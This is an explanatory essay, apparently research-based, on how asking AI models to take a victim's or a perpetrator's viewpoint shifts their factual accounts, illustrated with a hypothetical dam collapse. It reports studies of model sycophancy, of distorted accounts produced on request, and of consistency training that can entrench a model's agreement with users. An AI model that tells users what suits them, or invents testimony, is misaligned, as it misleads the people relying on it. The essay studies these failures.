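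In earlier research with people, the rating rose by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale when the victim suffered a minor harm. DeepSeek V3.1 also gave Lucia 0.5 points more. The rise was larger for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.7), ChatGPT 5 Instant (0.9), ChatGPT 5 Thinking (1.4) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.9). Each figure comes from about ten runs of a single story, which is too little to rank the models reliably, but all five erred in the same direction.

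Results for a story about sexual assault were patchy. Some models refused to rate the victim, and two gave the woman the maximum score of 9 even when nobody had harmed her, so her score could not rise when someone had. People in the earlier research thought less of a victim who had first consented to some intimacy. The two ChatGPT models did not rate such a victim lower, but they gave the maximum score in both versions, so a small penalty could have gone unnoticed.

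An answer can sympathise with victims and still be vague about who harmed them. For example, a default answer could praise the residents' courage but refer only to "shortcomings in oversight". Speaking as a resident would then add more sympathy, and it would correct the omission only if the answer also mentioned the regulator. The country-swap results are another reason for caution, because the models' arguments weren't equally forceful for every victim.

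### Imagining another mind

An adopted viewpoint has its own problems with accuracy, which psychologists have studied in people. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective helps someone understand that person. In a survey of 336 people, about 68% predicted that it would improve performance on tests like those in the experiments.

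In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from their faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to take the stranger's perspective reported trying harder to do so, but on average they were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate than people given no special instructions. The difference was statistically significant in only 4 of 17 comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction didn't help. It also didn't reliably help in later experiments with friends and couples, who had much more information to draw on.

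Taking another person's perspective made people less egocentric, meaning less inclined to assume that others know and want the same things they do. This can reduce accuracy when two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed those preferences matched their own.

In the final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining that person's perspective didn't. Epley and Eyal's review *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019) likewise recommends asking people directly, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell when their method is effective. Someone who has imagined life below the dam may therefore feel better informed without being any more accurate.

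These experiments tested whether people can infer what others are thinking, which is different from working out who skipped an inspection. An instruction to think of the residents could still help a person or a model notice the licence extension, which was already in the user's prompt, but it couldn't reveal whether the managers knew about the crack.

### How victims and perpetrators tell a story

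A real resident has information that nobody else has, but being harmed also affects how people tell a story. For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people to write about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. As victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible and the damage as lasting, whereas as perpetrators they usually described their own behaviour as understandable and the incident as closed.

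A perpetrator who considers the matter closed will miss harm that continues, and a victim who finds the act incomprehensible may miss its cause. The simulated survivor of the Afghan gold mine collapse, for example, described the losses but gave no cause.

The 1990 study can't show who was more accurate, since the two sets of stories were about different events. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (Stillwell and Baumeister, 1997), participants all read the same story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that both groups distorted the story to the same extent, in opposite directions. The participants hadn't lived through the events themselves, so taking a side was enough to change what they wrote. This makes them a closer parallel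 to a model with a persona than real victims are.

Models can depart much further from the record when a prompt asks for the responsible party's version. Ortu and colleagues repeated their test with prompts that requested the distorted account, such as a post defending a country against "false accusations". The share of answers that failed rose from 10.6–31.6% to 80.7–96.9%. They call this a failure of robustness, although on the performance view some of these answers are simply arguments the user requested. Either way, a reader who wanted the facts would have done much better with the default answer. The study didn't include matching prompts requesting exaggerated accounts from the victims' side, so it can't show whether models would produce those as readily.

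### Judging harm and judging intent

Four studies of racial discrimination in the United States help to separate how a victim's viewpoint affects judgements of harm from how it affects judgements of intent. For the first, reported in *Pick your perspective*, Simon, Moss and O'Brien (2017) analysed 36 opinion columns about a White police officer's 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor, at Gates's home. White columnists were more likely than Black columnists to take the officer's perspective and deny that he had acted intentionally. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they wrote about the harm to Gates.

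In the second study, 224 adults read about a shop cashier who wrongly detained a Black teenager. Both Black and White participants saw more discrimination when the cashier's words suggested a racial motive. Black participants also tended to see more discrimination when the teenager suffered greater harm, though that effect was weak, while the amount of harm made no significant difference to White participants. US law recognises both intentional unequal treatment and unjustified unequal effect as discrimination, so neither group was simply mistaken, and part of their disagreement was about what the word covers.

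The other two studies tested perspective-taking directly. Participants read about Tyrone Williams, a Black accountant whom a company had rejected because of an employment test. Black people made up 20% of applicants but 4% of new employees, and an analyst had found questions on the test that were culturally biased and irrelevant to the job. Williams was out of work for months and lost his home. Some participants imagined being Williams, and others tried to stay objective.

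White participants who imagined being Williams saw more harm in both studies, but they also saw more intent. In the fourth study, which also included Black participants, average ratings of harm rose from 5.31 to 6.31 on a scale from 0 to 8, and ratings of intent from 5.46 to 6.15. Black participants' ratings of intent hardly changed.

The case file contained plenty of evidence of harm, including the foreclosure. It contained much less about whether anyone at the company meant to exclude Black applicants, and in the fourth study Williams alleged this. Taking the victim's perspective therefore raised ratings of both harm, which was well supported, and intent, which was poorly supported, much as the resident's answer adds both the licence extension and the managers' knowledge. Simon and colleagues present perspective-taking as a way to increase White people's recognition of discrimination, which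 assumes that the higher ratings were more accurate. That is plausible for harm but harder to show for intent. The comparison group may also have given lower ratings because it was told to stay objective.

### How well models estimate a group's view

Even if a model can't know what one resident thinks, it may still estimate residents' average view well. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each target group had said whether they personally found a comment toxic. The researchers then asked models, and separate groups of people, what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find it toxic.

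The GPT models tested had smaller errors than individual human estimators for all three groups, even when the estimators belonged to the group. One estimate from a model was about as good as the average of three to five group members' personal ratings. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, so her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Averaging the answers of four women reduces it to 0.06. A model that guesses 35% is badly off, but its squared error is also about 0.06 (0.25²), so it can match the four women without knowing anything they don't.

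Models did worse when the group was small or narrowly defined. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one large model's error rose as the researchers made the group more specific, and it was generally higher for less common groups. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree on. The former residents below one particular dam are also a very small, narrowly defined group.

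Reasoning at length before answering didn't reliably improve a model's estimate and sometimes made it much worse. Amin and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it had shifted from estimating how many people would object to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. In the dam case, a model asked what share of residents blame the regulator might instead work out how much blame the regulator deserves and report that.

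A good estimate of a group's average can still misrepresent its members. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued this in "Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups" (2025), using studies with 3,200 people and four models now several generations old. Online text seldom states its author's identity, so a model told to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards likely continuations, so repeated answers from one persona vary less than real people's answers. Newer models may do better, but the bunching that Zahraei and colleagues found is the same kind of problem.

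Real groups can be very divided. A Harvard study of how people rate racism in tweets found average differences between racial groups but no shared view within them, according to PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* A person's race didn't reliably predict their ratings. A single simulated resident wouldn't show such divisions.

### Sorting what a viewpoint adds

An adopted viewpoint can add truth and error in the same sentence, so it makes more sense to judge each addition separately than to choose between the two answers. The last example below comes from an imagined longer version of the resident's original answer.

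| What the resident adds | Kind of addition | What could settle it | What the assistant should say in its own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator extended the licence despite the skipped inspections | Established fact | The inquiry's findings already do | State it plainly |
| The managers knew about the crack | Contested claim | Emails, repair records, testimony | Say that it is disputed |
| "I no longer have neighbours" | Report of experience | Statements from people who lived there | Quote a real statement, or raise it as something to ask about |
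| "The siren failed at four in the morning" | Invention | Nothing in the record mentions it | Leave it out |

There is an actual dispute about whether the managers ignored a crack, whereas the model made up the failed siren. That difference separates these categories, even though the failed siren is no less believable. If the user then pastes in a news report about a siren that stayed silent, the claim is no longer an invention, and the assistant should judge it by the quality of the report.

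Reports of experience are the hardest to classify, because their value as evidence depends on who is speaking. A former resident who says "I no longer have neighbours" is giving testimony, and there may be no better evidence on that subject. The same sentence from a model is at most a prediction of what residents would say, because there is no such person behind it. The results from Amin and colleagues suggest that such predictions can be good for common reactions in large groups. They are less reliable for a small community or an unusual loss. The exaggeration scores of directly affected personas are another reason not to treat vivid detail as evidence.

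The table lists only what the resident's answer adds. That answer also omits the statement that the managers' knowledge is in dispute, so a careful check has to include both additions and omissions.

The manager's answer can be sorted the same way. The denial about the crack is a contested claim, but the regulator's decision to extend the licence, which the manager mentions as an excuse, is an established fact that the default answer left out. A user who had asked only for the manager's side would also have learned about the extension, so it is no evidence that the resident's position gives a special advantage on questions of blame. The skipped inspections are different, since the resident mentions them and the manager doesn't.

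## What consistency can be measured and trained, and what it can cost

Anyone who sorts an answer's claims one by one can also count them, and use the counts to measure the assistant's consistency and candour separately.

### Counting claims

Let C be the set of claims that the evidence supports, and A(v) the set of claims that an answer asserts from viewpoint v. Three numbers then describe the answers:

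coverage(v) = (number of claims in both A(v) and C) / (number of claims in C)

error(v) = number of claims in A(v) that are not in C

inconsistency = highest coverage − lowest coverage, across the viewpoints tested

Suppose the inquiry into the dam publishes a longer report that supports six claims, and the assistant answers again at greater length. All the numbers here are invented.

| Supported claim | Default answer | As a resident | As the manager |
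|---|---|---|---|
| The collapse destroyed 40 homes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waste polluted wells downstream | Yes | Yes | No |
| The operator skipped two of three inspections | No | Yes | No |
| The regulator extended the licence | No | Yes | Yes |
| The regulator knew about the skipped inspections when it did so | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody has established whether the managers knew about the crack | Yes | No | No |
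| Coverage | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Error | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The default answer still mentions "shortcomings in inspection and oversight", but that earns no credit because it doesn't specify who did what. The resident's two unsupported claims are that the managers knew about the crack and that a siren failed. The manager's one unsupported claim is that nobody knew. Inconsistency is 5/6 − 2/6, or 0.5.

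Suppose another assistant makes only the default answer's three claims, whatever viewpoint the user requests. Its inconsistency and error are both zero, but it is not candid, because it never mentions the skipped inspections or the licence. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which measures how far a user's confident wording shifts a model's position, acknowledges that its metric has the same weakness, since a model that ignored all user input would score well without being trustworthy or useful.

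The inconsistency figure can also miss real differences, because two answers could each cover three claims and have none in common. It helps to count the claims that appear from some viewpoints but not others, which here is five of the six. Drawing up the list also takes judgement. Merging the two findings about the licence into one would raise the default answer's coverage from 50% to 60% even though the answer stayed the same, and a plain count gives the polluted wells and the regulator's decision equal weight.

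*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) introduces PerspectiveBench, a test that likewise gives separate scores for the required content an answer includes and the content it should have left out. On the simplest questions, leading models included most of the required content but also added a lot from outside the requested perspective. PerspectiveBench counts these additions as faults even when they are true. This scoring suits a student who needs one school of thought's explanation of an event, but an assistant answering as a resident could lose marks for admitting that nobody has established what the managers knew.

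### Separating substance from tone

Counting claims ignores tone by design, but several common tests of sycophancy depend on it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined what those tests detect. They chose posts from the Reddit forum used in *ELEPHANT* where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong, and collected replies from four models: Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

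Each reply got a sycophancy score from 0 to 4, with a point each for validating the poster, giving advice indirectly, accepting the poster's framing and sounding more positive than a comparison reply. The researchers also scored conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows willingness to engage with a view the speaker doesn't share, such as saying "I can see why you were upset" before disagreeing. Among replies that blamed the poster, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, because both scores include validation and positivity.

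To test whether receptive language itself raised the sycophancy scores, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite the human comments more receptively while keeping each commenter's verdict and reasons. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply, so a comment could score as more sycophantic while still telling the poster they were wrong. The automated check covered only the verdict, not the reasons. In the dam case, a rewrite that still blamed the operator but changed "skipped two inspections" to "could have inspected more often" might pass this check.

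In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that reached the same conclusion. They rated the quality of the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them, and would rather take a problem of their own to the person who wrote them. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong had the same preferences. Rewriting model-written replies raised their quality rating by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already fairly receptive. Forum comments can be very rude, so some of the larger gain may reflect how harsh the originals were. Participants were also guessing how someone else would react to criticism.

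Isley and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured the person asking. Each model judged each dispute twice, once as the poster wrote it and once in a third-person version about "Person A". Each pair of replies scored 1 if the first-person reply put less fault on the poster, 0 if it put more, and 0.5 if the two agreed. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, a slight lean towards the poster. The other three averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no overall lean towards the poster.

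This result is more encouraging than the older ones on changed narration, but an average near 0.5 shows only that the changes cancel out. A model that was softer on the user in 30% of disputes and harsher in another 30% would also score 0.5. The older studies counted every changed verdict, so their figures aren't comparable with this one.

The comparison also ignores some differences that coverage would count. In one dispute, a student wanted a friend to pay for a phone that broke when the friend tackled the student during horseplay. The first-person reply said that the friend had not been reckless or negligent, while the third-person reply gave her some responsibility for the tackle. The judge recorded no difference because both replies concluded that the student shouldn't expect her to pay. A model could name an additional responsible party from only one viewpoint without affecting this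 score.

The researchers also tried to make two of the models more receptive. Telling them to be receptive also made them softer on the user, moving Claude's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers got better results by having each model write its judgement first, then telling it to revise the wording but stay faithful to that judgement. Both models became much more receptive, while Claude's score rose only to 0.48 and Gemini's to 0.50. An assistant that has to break bad news to a mine manager should likewise decide who did what before it decides how to say it.

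### When sycophancy appears in training

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on people's preferences. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, since people like agreement.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three small models whose developers released a copy from each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three tests. One challenges a model's correct answer to see whether it gives way, another has a user state political or philosophical opinions to see whether the model agrees, and *ELEPHANT* looks for protection of the user's self-image. These are averages across the three models:

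| Sycophancy score | Text predictor | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

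The findings of Isley and colleagues are a reason to interpret the large jump in the bottom row cautiously. It came mostly from the measures of validation and indirectness, so fine-tuning may partly have taught the models to be polite. The top row has a different problem because it reports a rate of changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that such a rate depends on both how hard a user's claim pushes a model and how firmly the model held its answer, and that the later training stages change the firmness far more than the push.

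Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning, and datasets involving personas tended to score high. This may be relevant to viewpoint prompts, but it doesn't show that persona data causes sycophancy.

Preference training can't be fully ruled out as a cause either. The preferred answers showed more of the sycophantic pattern than the rejected ones in all three models. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already had preference training, so preferences may have shaped it indirectly. Still, a developer who wants a more candid default answer has reason to check the example answers as well as the ratings. If the examples all use wording like "shortcomings in oversight", the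 model will have learned to write that way before anyone rates its answers.

### How consistency training works

In consistency training, a developer trains a model to respond alike to two versions of a prompt that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. An early version for language models comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

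1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question plainly, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a line in which the user suggests an answer, chosen at random.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

The suggestion is random and therefore sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore it rather than contradict it. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the training target is the model's own response without the suggestion.

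Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made GPT-3.5 choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points. In a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions, the effect fell only to 16 points. The training also reduced the average effect of eight kinds of bias it hadn't covered, from 43 to 27 points. It cut the effect of a user asking "Are you sure?" from 50 to 17 points, but the effect of the order of two options only from 51 to 49.

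Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order was hard to reduce because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. A viewpoint can also be hard to separate from the rest of a prompt. A developer can delete the sentence "I lived below the dam", but when a resident tells the whole story in the first person, deleting any one sentence won't remove the viewpoint.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on newer models. They also tried a variant that trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match its activity on the plain prompt. The table shows how often two of the models avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and their scores on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

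| Training | Gemma 3 27B avoids the suggestion | Gemma exam score | Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids the suggestion | Gemini exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Match its own plain answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Match its own internal activity | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Imitate old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

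Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with and improved less. The target answers in the bottom row come from a different, weaker model, so that row isn't consistency training.

In those versions, the model imitates responses that it recorded before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write a new response to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then rates each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word):

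gap = log P(word | altered prompt, model in training) − log P(word | plain prompt, frozen copy)

Training reduces the average gap. If the user's suggestion makes a word ten times more likely, the gap for that word is log 10, or about 2.3, and the model learns to use it less. Across three models, this training cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method cut it to 11.2%. The older method also lowered one model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, whereas the new one kept them within about 7 points of the original.

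All these sycophancy figures come from multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. None of the three studies trained a model to state the same facts when it speaks for itself as when it adopts an affected person's viewpoint.

### Levelling down

Suppose a developer applies the basic method to the dam and trains the resident's and manager's answers to match the default. Every answer now covers three of the six claims. Inconsistency falls from 0.5 to 0, and the three unsupported claims, including the invented siren, disappear. An auditor who tracked only inconsistency and error would report a success. But the training has also removed a correct accusation. No answer mentions the skipped inspections or the licence any more, and average coverage has fallen from 56% to 50%.

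Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general problem. They write the aim of training as a sum to maximise:

L + λφ

Here L rewards accuracy or quality on each prompt by itself, φ is 0 when related answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. An assistant that wrote "shortcomings" every time would get the best possible φ, so the researchers keep L in the sum to rule out such trivial solutions.

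The 2026 paper by Demir, Shen and colleagues, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, uses a training penalty that carries the same risk. The penalty is ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average quality scores of a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.02. It falls to zero if both become 0.8, but also if both become 0.6. Because the penalty by itself pushes the better answers down as well as the worse ones up, the method combines it with an ordinary reward for quality, which pushes both up.

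A developer can also choose a better target than the default answer, as Han and colleagues did for safety warnings. The frozen copy received a request for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes and a note that children under two shouldn't eat them uncut. The model in training received only the request and learned to warn of the danger unprompted. On topics the training hadn't covered, this approach beat the older method on two of three models and matched it on the third.

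For the dam, the frozen copy would receive the six findings with an instruction to include each one, and the model in training would receive the inquiry's report and a plain question. Training would then move the model's answer towards including all six findings, but it may also introduce new faults. In the published tomato example, the trained model gave the warning but declined to supply the recipe, although the frozen copy's instructions were to help and not to refuse. One of the three models also became worse at handling harmless requests. A model that learned to raise every finding might give the licence history to someone who asked only whether the water was safe.

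### Copying errors from the reference answer

Consistency training spreads whatever is in the reference answer to other prompts. Training Gemini to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its exam score by 24 points, an extreme case shown in the bottom row of the table above. Using the model's own fresh answers as references avoids that problem but assumes those answers are good.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, gave open models particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They made some models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which users' sums were always right, and these models then confirmed wrong sums too. Matching internal activity raised these models' rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points. Matching plain answers raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the results varied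 too much between runs to be sure of an increase. The same two methods reduced another fault, cheating on tests, by about 50 percentage points.

They think this happened because cheating took many forms and did not persist when the prompt changed, while agreeing with the user is a simple habit that works with any prompt. They say Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result because the models in that study mostly gave good answers to plain prompts, so there was good behaviour to copy. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in versions without the usual assistant training, but made almost no difference in versions that had it.

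Vague official phrasing is probably more like a simple habit than a fragile trick. If an assistant writes "shortcomings in oversight" about every accident, training it to agree with itself could make the phrase harder to remove. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. For candour, someone should also compare each reference answer with the evidence, because self-blinding can keep favouritism towards the user out of the answer but can't keep out vague phrasing.

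### Losing legitimate adaptation

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details might ignore too much. A homeowner who mentions living below the dam needs to hear about compensation, but an assistant that treated that detail as irrelevant would not mention compensation.

One remedy is to decide in advance which differences matter. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference changes what a correct answer requires. They trained for consistency only on pairs where the difference doesn't change the requirements. They also compared the answers' quality scores instead of their wording, so that answers could differ in names, pronouns or phrasing without penalty.

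Scores are hard to compare because the model that assigns them may rate the same answer differently depending on whom the prompt mentions. The researchers therefore rewrite one answer to fit the other prompt, for example by changing "she" to "he", and score both answers under the same prompt. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality, and the models still adapted when the information was relevant.

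As with the companies' tests of even-handedness, answers can score equally well on quality and still differ in substance. A developer who cares about candour could therefore replace the general score with measures of how much each answer covers and how much it gets wrong.

A model could also lose the ability to take a viewpoint at all. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions that people with different values would make differently. They always rewarded the same side, which was individual choice in one case and the good of the group in another. The models soon favoured the trained side by default, and with further training they also got worse at answering from the other side when told to.

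On most of the questions where this failed, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested perspective, so refusal was not the main reason. Further training only on questions that asked for this match, such as "Which of these two responses puts the group first?", restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default unchanged. The experiments concern values on which both sides were reasonable, and the one-sided training was more extreme than a developer would normally use. But they suggest that a model drilled to give one account of every disaster could become poor at playing the manager when a union representative wants to rehearse. Including questions such as "Which of these statements would the manager make?" in the training might prevent that.

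### Choosing pairs of prompts for the dam

The costs depend heavily on which prompts a developer pairs and what the training holds constant. A plain question about who was responsible could go with each of the following:

| Second prompt | Hold constant | Leave free |
|---|---|---|
| "I lived below the dam. Who was responsible?" | All six findings | Order, tone, advice about compensation |
| "Consider the residents' position. Who was responsible?" | All six findings | Emphasis, extra questions about harm |
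| "You are a resident. Who was responsible?" | No contradiction of the findings, and no guess presented as fact | Voice, anger, which findings come up |
| "Write a scene in which a resident of an invented valley blames the mine" | Nothing | Everything |

In the top two rows the assistant speaks for itself, so its coverage and error should match those of a good default answer. In the third row the advocate's rule applies, so errors are still faults, but low coverage is a fault only if the user has no other way to learn what the character left out.

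All the pairs should use a reference answer that somebody has checked against the inquiry. The developer should then test the model on other disasters and look first at how much its default answer covers. If it doesn't cover more than before, a fall in inconsistency is no evidence that the model has become more candid.
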